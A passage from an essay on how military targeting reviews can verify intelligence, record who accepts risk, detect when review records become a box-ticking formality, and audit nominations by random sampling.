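The reviewer should therefore send the Building 14 nomination back. Both sets of checks might take an hour, and either could lower the judgment below "likely". The reviewer should also ask R1's handler how the informant knew of the meetings, but an answer could take weeks. Whether to wait for it depends on what the commander would lose by waiting.

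Even after those checks, the evidence might fit a commander's home as well as his headquarters. If so, the reviewer should not approve the nomination with the word "likely", and staff should look for evidence that distinguishes a home from a headquarters, rather than more reports that a commander is there.

When a target may move within the hour, the reviewer can pass the nomination with the open question at the top, and the commander can sign an exception that accepts the risk and records the time and reason. After Minab, The New York Times' sources still could not say who had failed to verify the data. A signed exception would have shown who was responsible on the first day. Having to write "expediency" as the reason for relying on a ten-year-old entry might also have prompted an officer to look at a photograph first.

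Existing vetting can already do all this, as some in the military would point out, but commanders may skip it. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether CENTCOM used it before the Iran strikes. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill targeting jobs. A rule requiring more review would therefore have required more staff to carry it out.

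### When the record becomes a formality

A command could fill in every field for every nomination and learn almost nothing from the records. The most familiar sign of this would be B2 ratings throughout, as in the 1968 exercise, and another would be the same source descriptor for dozens of informants. ICD 206 allows a descriptor to be copied from the original report, so repetition within one source's reports is harmless. But if different sources have identical descriptors, somebody is probably copying text instead of describing each source.

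A complete absence of contradicting items would be more worrying. Suppose that one building in 50 really has a report against it. If staff searched properly, the chance that 200 nominations in a row would show no contradictions is

0.98²⁰⁰ = 0.02.

A commander who saw 200 such records should consider whether the search was inadequate before concluding that the targets are sound. The true rate is unknown, but a command could estimate it by having a separate team run a thorough search on a random sample of nominations.

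A program can also record whether reviewers opened the items and how long they spent on them. A reviewer who passes 100 nominations in ten minutes spends six seconds on each, not the minute per item. If a reviewer never returns a nomination, the reason may be excellent staff, and the planted faults would show whether it is.

None of these figures should become a goal in itself. If a command penalises too many B2s, officers will mix in a few C3s, and if it demands contradicting items, they will add trivial ones. Language models make this easier because they can write a different descriptor for each source without any new information about it.

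An independent team could audit 1,000 records by choosing 50 at random, opening the original items and searching again for contradictions and copies. If the team found no serious fault in any of the 50, as many as 6 percent of the full set, or about 60 nominations, could still plausibly have one. At two hours a record, the audit would take 100 hours, slightly longer than reading the items in all 1,000 records once.
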